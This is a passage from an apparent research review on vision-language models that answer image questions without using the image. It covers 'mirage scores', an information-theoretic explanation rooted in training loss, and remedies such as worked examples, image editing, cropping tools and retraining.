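Withholding the picture, as Agrawal and colleagues did in 2016, is a simpler way to measure how much a model can answer from memory and the wording of the question. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that current models often answer as if they had seen a picture when there is none. It defines a model's "mirage score" on a test as its accuracy without the pictures divided by its accuracy with them. A model that scores 45% without pictures and 60% with them has a mirage score of 75%. The tests in the study had average mirage scores of 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the high end.

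A high mirage score points to a problem with the test more than with the model. If the wording reveals the answer, a model can be right with or without the picture and still use the picture when it has one. Guessing also raises the score. On questions with four options, a model that guesses without the picture gets 25%, so if it gets 50% with the picture, its mirage score is 0.5, even though all its accuracy above chance comes from using the picture.

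*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares individual answers given with and without the image. This is only a proxy for whether the model used the image, which the paper acknowledges can't be determined from an answer alone. Altering the image is a better test, because an answer from memory will then be wrong.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation for why training allows this. It extends the reasoning about "How many" questions, where always answering "2" paid off. Let V be the picture, Q the question and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores the picture has an average training loss higher than the best model overall by exactly

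I(A; V | Q),

the information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. If this quantity is small, training gives the model little reason to look. Suppose that the answer to some yes-or-no question is "yes" for 95% of the pictures it comes with. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 without looking has an average loss of 0.29 bits, while a perfect model has a loss of 0. Looking can save at most those 0.29 bits per question, compared with a full bit if the answers were evenly split.

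For 46.1% of the questions across the study's ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the picture. This count includes lucky guesses, since only one of the five models had to be right. Seeing the picture raised accuracy by between 1.2 percentage points in one area and 77.3 in another. A model trained mostly on questions like those in the area with the smallest gain would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring the pictures.

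### Remedies

Besides warnings, researchers have tried giving models examples. Yan and colleagues showed nine models five other altered problems with their solutions, which raised scores on altered problems by 10.3 points on average. Scores rose by 12.5 points when the models instead saw the original version of the same problem with its solution, along with the notice about literal wording. The best result, 49.4% for o1, was far below its 86.1% on the originals. On the problems that have no solution, the notice and one example of another unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's score from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3.1% to 11.3%.

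Showing a model an example can also cause new errors. When Huang and colleagues showed o1-mini the original problem and solution before the hard version, it solved 24 problems it had previously missed but missed 24 it had previously solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27. The original solution contains useful mathematics, but it also demonstrates a method that is wrong for the hard version. Vo and colleagues found that examples such as five-legged pumas did not help models with altered pictures, and that some reasoning models' responses cast doubt on the examples.

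When Jang and colleagues made Qwen3-32B stop reasoning early, its score on altered AIME problems rose from 33.3% to 53.7%, but its score on the originals fell from 75.4% to 31.1%. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, more reasoning raised the accuracy of four newer models on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. In the 2025 study, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined.

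Making the subject harder to recognise worked better in one study than in the other. Vo and colleagues removed the background, for example by cutting out the altered part or redrawing the pattern on its own. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which gained only 4.3 points. They point out that a leg or a feather can still reveal which animal it is. Both methods need someone to find the relevant part first, so they are more useful as evidence about the cause than as practical fixes.

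Letting a model crop and enlarge the picture with software tools would avoid that problem. Given such tools, o4-mini used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. Models with special training in counting reached 36.02% and gave the familiar answer less than half as often as the five leading models.

In 2021, retraining on altered passages had a much larger effect than any of these prompts, though it covered one kind of edit and a model that is small by current standards. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also proposes changing the training. Under the usual objective, a model that ignores the picture can come very close to the lowest possible loss, so the paper replaces that objective with one that such a model can't minimize.
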